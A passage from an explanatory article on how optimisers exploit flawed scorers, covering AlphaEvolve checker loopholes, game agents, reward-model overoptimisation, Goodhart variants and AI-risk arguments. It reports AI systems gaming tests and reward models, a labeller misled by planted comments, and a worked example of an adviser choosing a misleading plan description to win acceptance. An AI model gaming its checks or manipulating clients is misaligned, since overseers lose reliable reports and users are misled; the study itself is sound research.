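Such problems also occur in mathematics, where the conditions are exact but the program that checks them often isn't. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their AlphaEvolve experiments, in which the system exploited shortcuts in the checking code. In one such shortcut, the code tested only a limited number of points for a condition that was supposed to hold everywhere.

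Suppose a function must never be negative, but the checker looks only at whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, but it equals −1 halfway between them. A finer set of points would catch this function but miss one that oscillates faster. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians in the project, wrote in a November 2025 blog post (copied online as *math discovery at scale*) that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding such exploits, using degenerate cases or scoring that was too forgiving of approximate solutions.

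The moving sofa problem shows how much care it can take to build a sound scorer. The aim is to find the largest rigid shape that can pass around a right-angled bend in a corridor. The team also tried a three-dimensional version with two bends in different planes. AlphaEvolve proposed a path of shifts and turns. The scorer started with a shape that filled the corridor and removed every part that left the corridor along that path. If the scorer checked only widely spaced points on the path, a shape could cut through a corner between them and appear larger than any shape that can actually make the turn.

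The researchers therefore broke the path into very small movements, represented the sofa as a cloud of points, and counted only the parts they could prove stayed inside for the whole journey. This gives a lower bound on the true volume. The best sofa had a guaranteed volume of 1.81 and an estimated volume of 1.84, compared with an estimated 1.77 for the larger of two earlier candidates. An error in this kind of score can only make a design look worse than it is, so a search can't raise the score by exploiting one.

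Other repairs restrict the design space. One problem was to arrange points and lines so that as many points as possible lay exactly on lines. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so a program using it can't reliably distinguish a point on a line from one very close to it. The team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes, for which a computer can calculate exactly. This stopped near misses from counting, but it also excluded some valid arrangements that can't be made from such points and lines.

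Despite the loopholes, the system improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 of the 67 problems and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). A mathematician can usually check a finished construction separately, using more exact methods that would be too slow to run thousands of times during the search.

### Earlier cases from games

Researchers who train game-playing programs knew of these problems long before language models wrote code. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course, as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but on average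 the agent scored 20 per cent more than human players.

A more recent case shows that a scorer may have a good record only because earlier searches were weak. In 2024 Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to play NetHack, a game set in a dungeon full of monsters. The agents had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, which earlier methods had often failed to do. The new agents received extra reward for what a language model judged to be progress, and they succeeded in 40 per cent of games.

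The researchers watched the games and found that the agents had stayed on the first level, where they killed and ate a yellow mould that made the player hallucinate. While the player hallucinates, every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random, and eventually one next to the player looked like the Oracle. The scorer checked only what was on the screen, so it recorded a success. Earlier agents had not exploited this flaw, probably because they rarely explored the game well enough to find it.

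### Predictors far from their data

In all these cases, someone could find the mistake by reading the scoring code, but a surrogate model has no faulty line to find. It is usually most accurate for designs like those it learned from, and a search for the highest prediction tends to move away from those designs.

Suppose the hardness of an alloy is x(10 − x), where x is the percentage of some additive, from 0 to 10. An engineer who doesn't know this formula has tested 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent and measured 9, 16, 21 and 24. The straight line that best fits these results is 5 + 5x, which is off by only 1 at each tested point. But the line keeps rising, so a search that uses it to find the hardest alloy will choose 10 per cent additive, where the predicted hardness is 55 and the true hardness is 0. The hardest alloy actually has 5 per cent additive and a hardness of 25.

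A neural network has a more complicated shape than a line, and a design may have hundreds of variables instead of one, so predictions can go wrong in far more ways. Outside the data, some predictions will be too low and others too high, and a search for the maximum selects the ones that are too high. The controller trained in the imitation of Doom exploited errors of this kind.

Philipp Renz and colleagues tested for the same problem in drug design in 2019. For each of three proteins, they divided the molecules with known activity into two halves, trained a predictor on one half, and had the search optimise that predictor's score. They also trained two control predictors that the search never used, one on the same half with different random numbers and one on the other half. Molecules that were really better should have scored higher on all three predictors. Instead, the optimised predictor's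 scores rose well above those of both controls. The gap between the two predictors trained on the same half can only come from quirks of one trained predictor, since both learned from the same molecules.

Maxime Langevin and colleagues disputed part of this in 2022. They found that the predictors already gave different scores to high-scoring molecules in the original data, before any search, and that the gap closed when they used better predictors. This points to the predictors, rather than the search methods, as the cause. Better predictors are easier to build for a laboratory with plenty of data than for one that needs a surrogate because each measurement is expensive.

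### Teaching a predictor to be pessimistic

Brandon Trabucco and colleagues at Berkeley proposed **conservative objective models** in 2021 for the hardest version of the problem, in which a search has a fixed set of past measurements and can't make new ones until it has finished. They train the predictor to give low scores to the designs the search would otherwise move towards.

1. Start from designs in the data and repeatedly adjust them in whatever direction raises the current prediction.
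2. Lower the prediction for the designs this produces, and raise it for those in the data.
3. At the same time, keep the predictions for the data close to the measurements.
4. Repeat throughout training, then run a search of limited length on the finished predictor, starting from the best known design.

If f(x) is the prediction for a design x and y is its measured value, training minimises

½ × average over the data of (f(x) − y)² + α × [average of f over the searched designs − average of f over the data]

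The number α sets the strength of the penalty. In the alloy example, the searched design is x = 10, or 10 per cent additive. With α = 0.5, the slope of the best line falls from 5 to 2, and its prediction for that design falls from 55 to 32.5. The line still rises outside the data, where it should fall, and it now fits the measurements less well. A neural network can do better because its curve can rise within the data and fall outside it.

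The group published Design-Bench, a set of test problems for such methods, in 2022. In each problem, the search can use data only on designs worse than the best known ones. In one task, the designs are DNA sequences eight letters long that should bind strongly to a protein. Laboratory measurements exist for all 65,536 sequences, but the search can use only the lower-scoring half. Other tasks involve superconducting materials and the bodies of simulated four-legged robots. Each method proposes 128 designs, and the table gives the score of the best one, where 0 is the worst design in the full data and 1 is the best.

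| Task | Best design shown to the search | Ordinary predictor | Conservative predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA binding | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Superconductors | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Ant-like robot | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Dog-like robot | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

On the ant-like robot, optimising the ordinary predictor gave a much worse body than the one the search started with, and the conservative penalty solved the problem. On DNA and superconductors, the ordinary predictor did slightly better than the conservative one. The penalty helps when predictions outside the data are badly wrong but makes the designs somewhat worse when those predictions are right, and a user who can't run new tests can't be sure which is the case. The superconductor result is also less certain than the others, because its final score comes from another learned predictor rather than from measuring a material.

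Researchers have reported higher average scores on Design-Bench for many later methods, but a 2025 review of the field by Minsu Kim and colleagues still treats unreliable predictions for designs outside the data as a central challenge. A conservative predictor also works against one of the main reasons for using a machine search, because it gives low scores to unfamiliar designs and can't distinguish those that only appear good from real discoveries that nobody has measured yet.

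Some exploits of a predictor look ordinary. Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a language model for too long to score well on a predictor of how positive a text was, and the model began to turn every story into a wedding party. Usually the change of subject made sense, but at least once the model ended a story abruptly and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Dharna and colleagues quote Christiano's explanation that a weak predictor is probably more confident that weddings are happy than it is about other happy events. The predictor was right about weddings, but its score was a poor measure of how well a story continued. Looking for text unlike the predictor's training data might not have revealed the problem.

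### Language models as judges

When no program can measure what people want, researchers increasingly ask a language model to judge the candidates. The language model is also a learned predictor, and a search can find inputs that mislead it. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models, among other loopholes.

Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues had a similar problem with Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 system that uses MAP-Elites to find varied prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. The score was the probability, according to a learned classifier, that the response was unsafe. The search produced odd text that confused both the model and the classifier, which began to label harmless responses as unsafe. The archive filled up with prompts that didn't work. The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compares two responses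 instead of scoring each one, and Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that this resisted exploitation better.

In another system, ACES, the misleading text was a false statement. ACES, which Julien Pourcel and colleagues published in 2024, is designed to generate programming puzzles that are as varied as possible. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution. Another, the labeller, reads the code and predicts which of ten programming skills the puzzle requires. The system files the puzzle under that combination of skills, with the goal of filling every combination.

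In one experiment, the archive started with only three puzzles. The first model began to put a long comment at the top of its code, listing skills the puzzle supposedly needed, such as searching a tree or manipulating text. The code below was often a simple script that used none of them. The solution still passed its tests because a comment has no effect on what a program does. But the labeller copied the skills from the comment, and the system filed the puzzle under them. Most of the combinations of skills filled up, and the collection appeared far more varied than it was.

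The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code, without the other model's description. That removes the easiest way to mislead the labeller, although a function called `search_tree` could still suggest a skill that the code doesn't use. Running the solution would show, for example, whether a function calls itself, but no simple test can show whether a puzzle requires a particular skill.

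## Why more search can widen the gap between score and aim

AlphaEvolve's search for better probes kept some designs that had scored well only by chance. The simplest kind of search shows how this happens and how the problem changes as the search gets longer.

### The best of n random draws

In **best-of-n** selection, a program draws n candidates at random, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the candidate's true value plus an error, and that the value and the error are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The scorer is then unbiased, because it overrates candidates as often as it underrates them.

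The winner, however, is an unusual candidate. A high score usually comes from both a high true value and a positive error. Since the two have the same distribution here, each accounts for half the score on average, so a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2.

| Draws | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Gap | Highest true value among the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
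| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winner of 1,000 draws is still better than the winner of 10, but the gap between its score and its true value is more than twice as large.

With normal errors of a different size, the share of the score that reflects true value is

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

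If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the share is a tenth. The highest-scoring of 1,000 draws then has a score of about 10 and a true value of about 1.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of each option and choose the highest. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

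The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then often wins on merit. (In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler replaced some of their figures for such cases after finding an error in their simulation, but this pattern remained.)

The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with what is already known about options of that kind. In the best-of-n example, this means halving every score. The halved scores are correct on average, but the same candidate still ranks first because halving doesn't change the order.

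Correcting for error can change which design wins if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose design A scores 3 on a test whose errors have a variance of 1, and design B scores 4 on a rougher test whose errors have a variance of 4. If true values have a variance of 1, A's expected true value is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and B's is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, so A wins after the correction. This correction requires knowing how much true values vary. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate this from the options themselves. A similar paper published a year later did the same, as a co-author recalls in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

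### Errors with heavy tails

With normal errors, true value keeps rising as the search gets longer. This need not happen if the errors are **heavy-tailed**, which means that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that selecting for ever higher scores can eventually bring no benefit at all. If X is the error and V the true value, their conditions are:

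1. X and V are independent.
2. V has a finite average.
3. X is subexponential. This is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
4. V has a much lighter tail than X. Precisely, for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, as t rises, the expected true value of candidates scoring above t approaches the average for all candidates. "Catastrophic" here means the search ends up no better than a random pick.

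Kwa and colleagues also proved a more reassuring result: the expected true value rises without limit if the error X and the true value V are independent, V has no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows. Normally distributed errors meet the last condition.

To see why the tail matters, suppose half of a large set of programs are correct, with a true value of 1, and half are wrong, with a true value of 0. The table gives the chance that a program with a given score is correct, for three kinds of error. Laplace errors have exponential tails, and Student's t errors (here with three degrees of freedom) have heavy tails.

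| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

A wrong program needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a correct one needs an error of only 9. If errors are normally distributed, an error near 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as one near 10, so a program that scores 10 is almost certainly correct. With the heavy-tailed errors, an error near 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as one near 10, so a score of 10 is weak evidence that the program is correct.

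*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proved that these three outcomes hold generally when true value has an upper limit. With enough draws, normal errors lead to the best possible true value, Laplace errors to a plateau, and heavy-tailed errors back to the average.

As the number of draws grows, the winner's expected true value rises before it falls back to the average. In the best-of-n example, suppose that one candidate in 1,000 also receives an enormous error that varies widely in size and is unrelated to its true value. If the draws include any such candidate, the one with the largest error wins, and its expected true value is 0. The chance of drawing none is 0.999^n. The winner's expected true value is therefore 1.08 after 10 draws, 1.60 after 100, 0.84 after 1,000 and practically zero after 10,000, while its score rises throughout.

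Heavy-tailed errors also defeat a common precaution. When developers train a language model to score well on a learned **reward model**, which predicts how much people will like an answer, they often penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is under the new model than under the old one. Kwa and colleagues proved that, if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true value. It only has to produce, very rarely, outputs that the reward model vastly overrates. For example, an output that scores a million adds about 10 to the average score if it appears once in 100,000 answers.

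Tests of two open reward models for heavy tails found mostly normal-looking scores, so this danger may be uncommon in practice. But the tests could cover only a tiny part of the possible text, and errors can do harm without heavy tails.

### Errors that depend on the true value

All the calculations so far assumed that errors are independent of true value. This is usually false for exploits. The schedule with 3 of 300 transactions was both useless and hugely overrated because it left out most of the work.

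Errors that are more spread out at some true values than at others can mislead a search, even if they are normal and average zero at every true value. Suppose again that half of the programs are correct and half wrong, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for correct programs and 2 for wrong ones. A program that scores 2 has a 67 per cent chance of being correct. The chance falls to 45 per cent at a score of 3, 14 per cent at 4 and 1.5 per cent at 5. The highest scores come almost entirely from wrong programs, because large errors are much more common among them. Gui and colleagues proved that, with normal errors of unequal spread, a long enough search ends at whichever true value has the largest spread. If that value is below average, the search does worse than a random pick.

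In a related example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal, and only candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have errors, which have a variance of 4. The true value of the top scorers approaches 1, not 0 as they say, because a candidate worth 1 needs a smaller error than one worth 0 to reach the same score. Their point still holds, because true value levels off here, whereas independent errors of this size would let it rise without limit.

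### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Researchers discuss these problems as **Goodhart's law**, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The usual modern version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

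**Regressional** Goodhart is the effect shown in the best-of-n table, where selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise it. The overrated probe designs are a real example. It affects every inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because one can correct the estimates as Smith and Winkler did.

In **extremal** Goodhart, the search reaches designs so unusual that the score no longer tracks the aim as it did for ordinary ones. For example, the straight line fitted to the alloy data was too simple to hold outside those data. In other cases, the relationship itself changes, as when an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* describes this form of Goodhart as harder to anticipate, because the change can be sudden.

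Causal Goodhart occurs when two things are correlated but changing one doesn't change the other. Suppose programs with many comments have had fewer bugs because careful programmers write both good comments and good code. A search that rewards comments will add comments without fixing the bugs.

**Adversarial** Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Suppose the firm with the water tank buys frames from a supplier and tests each one by loading the same joint. A supplier who knows this can strengthen that joint and use less steel everywhere else. The test may have worked well until suppliers learned about it.

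The forms can occur together, and they need different remedies. More accurate scoring reduces the first, for example, but does nothing about the comments.

### Attributes that the score leaves out

A score can also be exact but incomplete. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about this case in 2020, and Neth explains and criticises the theorem in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Each design has several attributes, such as stiffness and ease of inspection, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The score rises with some attributes and does not depend on the others. The theorem's resource assumption is that each design has limited resources and that raising any attribute uses some of them.

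As the search approaches the highest possible score, every attribute that the score ignores falls to its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose the top-scoring design had an ignored attribute above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free part of the budget, which the search could use to increase an attribute that the score includes. The new design would score higher, so the first one could not have been the top scorer.

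Neth gives a numerical example with two attributes, x and y, neither of which can go below 0. True value is x + y, the score is x alone, and the budget requires

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Let x be the stiffness of a frame and y its ease of inspection. The search starts from a frame with 3 of each. The theorem doesn't depend on the route, but the search might go like this:

| Stiffness (the score) | Ease of inspection | True value |
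|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

True value rises while the search uses up the rest of the budget. After that, adding stiffness means reducing inspection, and each further gain in stiffness takes away more inspection than the last. The best possible frame has 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64.

The theorem allows the final design to be better than the first. For example, a search that starts with 2 of each attribute has a true value of 4 and also ends at 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the ignored attributes can fall far enough. Neth objects that its main condition excludes any aim with a worst possible outcome.

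Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some ignored attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible design with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting design. In the example, it holds when the search starts with 3 of each attribute but not with 2. When it holds, the search must eventually do harm, though we can't tell from the theorem how soon.

The result also depends on the resource assumption. If an ignored attribute costs nothing, as in the choice between two equally cheap paints, making it worse does not improve the score, but the search does not protect it either. A constraint can help by raising the lowest permitted value. If the firm requires at least 3 for ease of inspection, the search stops at the second row of the table, only 0.06 below the best possible result.

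### Overoptimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true value of a language model's answers rises and falls as the answers are optimised. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated this "gold" model's score as the true value. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model preferred, and used these as the proxies.

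They then optimised answers for the proxy score, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score. In both cases, it rose at first and later fell. They described the curves by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n selection, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With R as the gain in gold score, the formulas are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

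reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at about 1,400 draws, and the gain would disappear at about 200 billion. The researchers found the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

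Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Overoptimisation was no worse when a larger model wrote the answers, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

If the proxies had only independent normal errors, the gold score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimised answers become less like those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that errors in these proxies depend on an answer's true value, since the reward models they tested did not seem to have heavy tails.

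The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

### Later results on data and search

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which true values are normally distributed. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

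√(min(log M, K))

The reason is similar to that in the best-of-n example. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random answers is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from about 3.8 to 5.2, so 500 times as much data allows only 37 per cent more improvement. The formula also implies that a search should go further only when more data supports it.

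Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 draws. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

Gui and colleagues looked for overoptimisation in public data covering 13 learned reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the same programming task. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at the best of 2 answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower at the best of 32. Three others lowered accuracy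 from the start, by as much as 17.1 points compared with choosing at random. Overoptimisation was uncommon in these data but serious where it occurred. A search of 32 draws can't reveal problems that appear only after thousands.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, considered the extreme case of an optimiser that always finds the highest-scoring outcome available. They calculated how much information about people's preferences the score must contain for the result to be acceptable. In their basic model, the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, and nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the score must contain at least a million times a certain number of bits, which depends on how rare good outcomes are. If the threshold for acceptable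 value is 0.5 and the typical value is close to 0.001, that number is about 4, so the score needs at least about 4 million bits.

The requirement is so large partly because the model rules out learning about one outcome from another. Marklund and colleagues also allow groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but argue that this need not reduce the requirement much. They also prove that a score containing very little information can still be useful if the optimisation is weak enough, provided that some default options are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

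### When more search is harmless

Gui and colleagues give an exact condition for best-of-n selection. Rank all possible candidates by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true value at rank u. The winner's expected true value is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

Extra draws shift the weight in this average towards the top ranks. With 64 draws, about half of the weight is on the top 1 per cent. If Q never falls as the rank rises, V never falls as n rises. If Q falls near the top and does not recover, a long enough search will do worse than a shorter one.

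The condition holds when the score is exact and the constraints are complete, because the highest-scoring feasible design is then the best one. The red-and-blue colouring problem and the search for large cap sets are examples. An exact score alone is not enough, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's unstable truss showed.

An inexact score can also be safe. Independent normal or Laplace errors satisfy the condition, although the winner will still be worse than its score suggests. Rescaling the scores is also harmless if it keeps them in the same order. If each score is a guaranteed minimum, as in the moving sofa problem, more search can only improve the guarantee.

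For most real scorers, nobody knows the shape of Q at the very top, and short searches give little evidence about it. If a bug affects one candidate in a million, a test with 1,000 draws has about a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting it. A search with a million draws has a 63 per cent chance, and if the bug gives a high enough score, the affected candidate will win.

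## What large search spaces imply for aligning capable AI

At worst, a badly scored steel frame falls down. The same mathematics applies when a program searches for plans of action, and there a bad winner could do much more damage. Some researchers argue on these grounds that very capable AI will be dangerous unless people take special care. Their argument has four premises:

1. Very capable AI systems will find plans by searching a huge space of possible actions.
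2. People can give such a system only a proxy for what they want.
3. A strong search will find plans that score well on the proxy and fail the true aim.
4. Some of those plans will do serious harm before anyone notices and stops them.

The design cases mainly support the third premise. For instance, the schedule with 3 of 300 transactions was a small plan of this kind. The cases provide much less evidence about the first and fourth premises. A 40-bit string can describe only a tank frame, so a search over such strings can't return any other kind of plan, such as one to steal the steel.

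### Two dangers in a program that only advises

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building advanced AI as a tool that gives advice but takes no action. His example, which *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that such tools may only seem safe. A tool versatile enough to do the work of a very capable agent may need a very powerful internal search, which could do harm in two ways.

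A search can go wrong through its answer, which may meet the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. A tool asked how to reduce the hours that drivers lose in traffic jams might recommend closing the city's bridges, because people who stay at home lose no time in traffic. Anyone would reject that plan, but a real plan might have thousands of steps, and, as Flint argued about designs, ordinary searches don't organise their products into parts that people can understand.

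The other danger arises during the search. A sophisticated program may also plan how to carry out its search, and that plan can be harmful too. A program looking for a better battery might work out that more computers would help, and break into other people's to get them. A person who reviews only the final answer would be too late to prevent the break-in.

Hill climbing and genetic algorithms can't do this, because a fixed rule determines each step. AgentDiscover is closer to what Bostrom described, since a language model directs the whole search and writes its own tools, but the problems were narrow and a separate server did the scoring. The design cases therefore give plenty of evidence for Bostrom's first danger and very little for his second.

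### Plans that people fail to imagine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed measuring search pressure in bits, has named several reasons why people might not foresee a harmful plan.

He calls a domain **rich** if it has too many irregular strategies for people to search, and if its known rules don't let them prove that a given event can't happen. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich. A chess game between two people in a room is richer than the rules of chess suggest, because a player could bribe the opponent or move a piece while nobody is looking. Layzell's search over circuits of ten transistors looked like a narrow problem until it made use of radio waves from nearby computers.

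In a rich domain, people may be unable to list everything an agent could do. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds and can't sharply predict its limits. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the room, because the novice can predict that it won't knock the board over. In a stronger form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that people don't know. For example, an eleventh-century builder who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house.

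An agent can surprise people without being more capable than they are overall, because it may simply search where they don't look. Yudkowsky thinks most stories about surprising algorithms are like this. Melvin was far less capable at physics overall than Krenn, but it found an arrangement that he had thought impossible.

An **unforeseen maximum** is a plan that scores higher than any the designers considered. Suppose they choose a score U because it ranks the best plan they can think of, X, above all the others they considered. The program searches more widely and finds a plan, X′, that has a higher U than X but that they would hate.

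*Unforeseen maximum* discusses Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2009 proposal that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing what it senses. He expected this to motivate science and art, because someone who understands a pattern can describe it more briefly. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build devices that encrypt long rows of zeros and then reveal the key. A billion encrypted zeros look random, so storing them takes about a billion bits. Once the AI has the key, it can describe them in under a thousand bits. The device can then repeat the process with a new key, and scientific discoveries are unlikely to produce compression gains as large.

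**Edge instantiation** is the further claim that the highest-scoring plan will usually be an extreme one. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* discusses Bill Hibbard's suggestion that AI should aim to make people smile, and that a program could learn to recognise smiles from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would get the most smiles by turning everything within reach into microscopic smiling faces. If each face is a tenth as wide, tall and thick, the same material makes a thousand times as many. Size isn't part of the score, so the faces become as small as possible, much as in the theorem about omitted attributes.

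His second example is an AI that has to fill a cauldron with four buckets of water. If more water always scores higher, the AI floods the room. If its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds machines to carry the water. If they give it a score of 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for anything else, it may still build machines that keep refilling the cauldron, because this raises the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

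### How well the design cases fit

Optimised designs do tend to lie at an edge. The lightest 39-bar truss carried exactly the permitted stress, and Gagné's lens was 20 metres thick because nobody had set a maximum. The NetHack agents fit another part of Yudkowsky's argument, that a score can seem sound while the AI is too weak to reach the bad maximum.

The cases give less clear support to Yudkowsky's claim that simple patches will keep failing. In hide-and-seek, one repair led to the next exploit. But a single filter removed every checkerboard from topology optimisation, and Thompson's search produced a conventional, robust circuit once the test included varied conditions. Those repairs worked because engineers understood the cause of the fault and had a fairly narrow design space. They show that the failure of patches is not a general law of optimisation, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's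 claim, which is about capable agents in rich domains, where both conditions may be absent.

Yudkowsky says edge instantiation also depends on two assumptions. The first is the **orthogonality thesis**, roughly that a system of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal, so a capable AI will not pursue what people meant unless someone builds it to. The second is that human values are complex. If they were simple, someone could write them down in full, and the plan that scored highest against that description would also be the best one.

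### Strong search without an open-ended agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that people will want extremely powerful design and planning systems, but denies that these systems must be agents with broad goals of their own. He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task.

For an engineering project, one service would discuss the client's wishes and turn them into a rough concept. Another would translate the concept into objectives and constraints, and a third would generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them. Others would screen the results before anyone built them. The project has limited materials, time and money, and none of the services is tasked with improving itself or deciding what state the world should be in. People stay involved because the purpose is to find out what they want, so their oversight is part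 of the work.

Drexler also argues that strong optimisation can make a service safer. Activity that doesn't help with the task uses computing time, so selection for efficiency tends to remove it. This should make a bridge-design service less likely to develop elaborate plans about anything other than bridges. Selection for efficiency doesn't prevent exploits, though, because an exploit can be the most efficient option. For example, leaving out 297 transactions presumably takes less work than scheduling them.

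An adviser that maximises results in the world has an incentive to manipulate its client, because advice has no effect unless the client follows it. Suppose an honestly described plan is worth 10 and the client has a 50 per cent chance of accepting it. A worse plan is worth 6, but the client has a 90 per cent chance of accepting it if the description is misleading. The adviser would choose the worse plan, because its expected value is 5.4 and the better plan's is 5.

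| | Value if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better plan, described honestly | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Worse plan, described misleadingly | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |

An adviser that maximises the last column chooses the misleading description. Drexler would have it maximise the first column, the value of the plan if the client accepts it. The chance of acceptance then doesn't affect the score, so the adviser gains nothing by persuading anyone. This removes one motive for deception, but the estimated values can still be wrong, and a wide search will favour plans whose value the adviser overestimates. Drexler notes that avoiding such plans depends on having good options and assessing them well.

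Drexler applies the same approach to curing cancer, a standard example in arguments about AI risk. Nate Soares had warned that an AI with this single goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that it would make no sense to hand all of cancer research to one system as one task, because it consists of many different jobs, from modelling cells to running trials. The law already requires human oversight of the riskiest ones.

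Drexler says that even with AI services, human oversight alone can't prevent enormous problems, since people may approve of things that harm them. He also says that competition may favour advice that appeals to clients over advice that helps them. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) raises a related worry, that AI services may be much better at measurable goals, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving a website's users something of real value. AI would then help people more with measurable goals than with vague ones, even if every service did its own task safely.

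### Pressure to remove the reviewer

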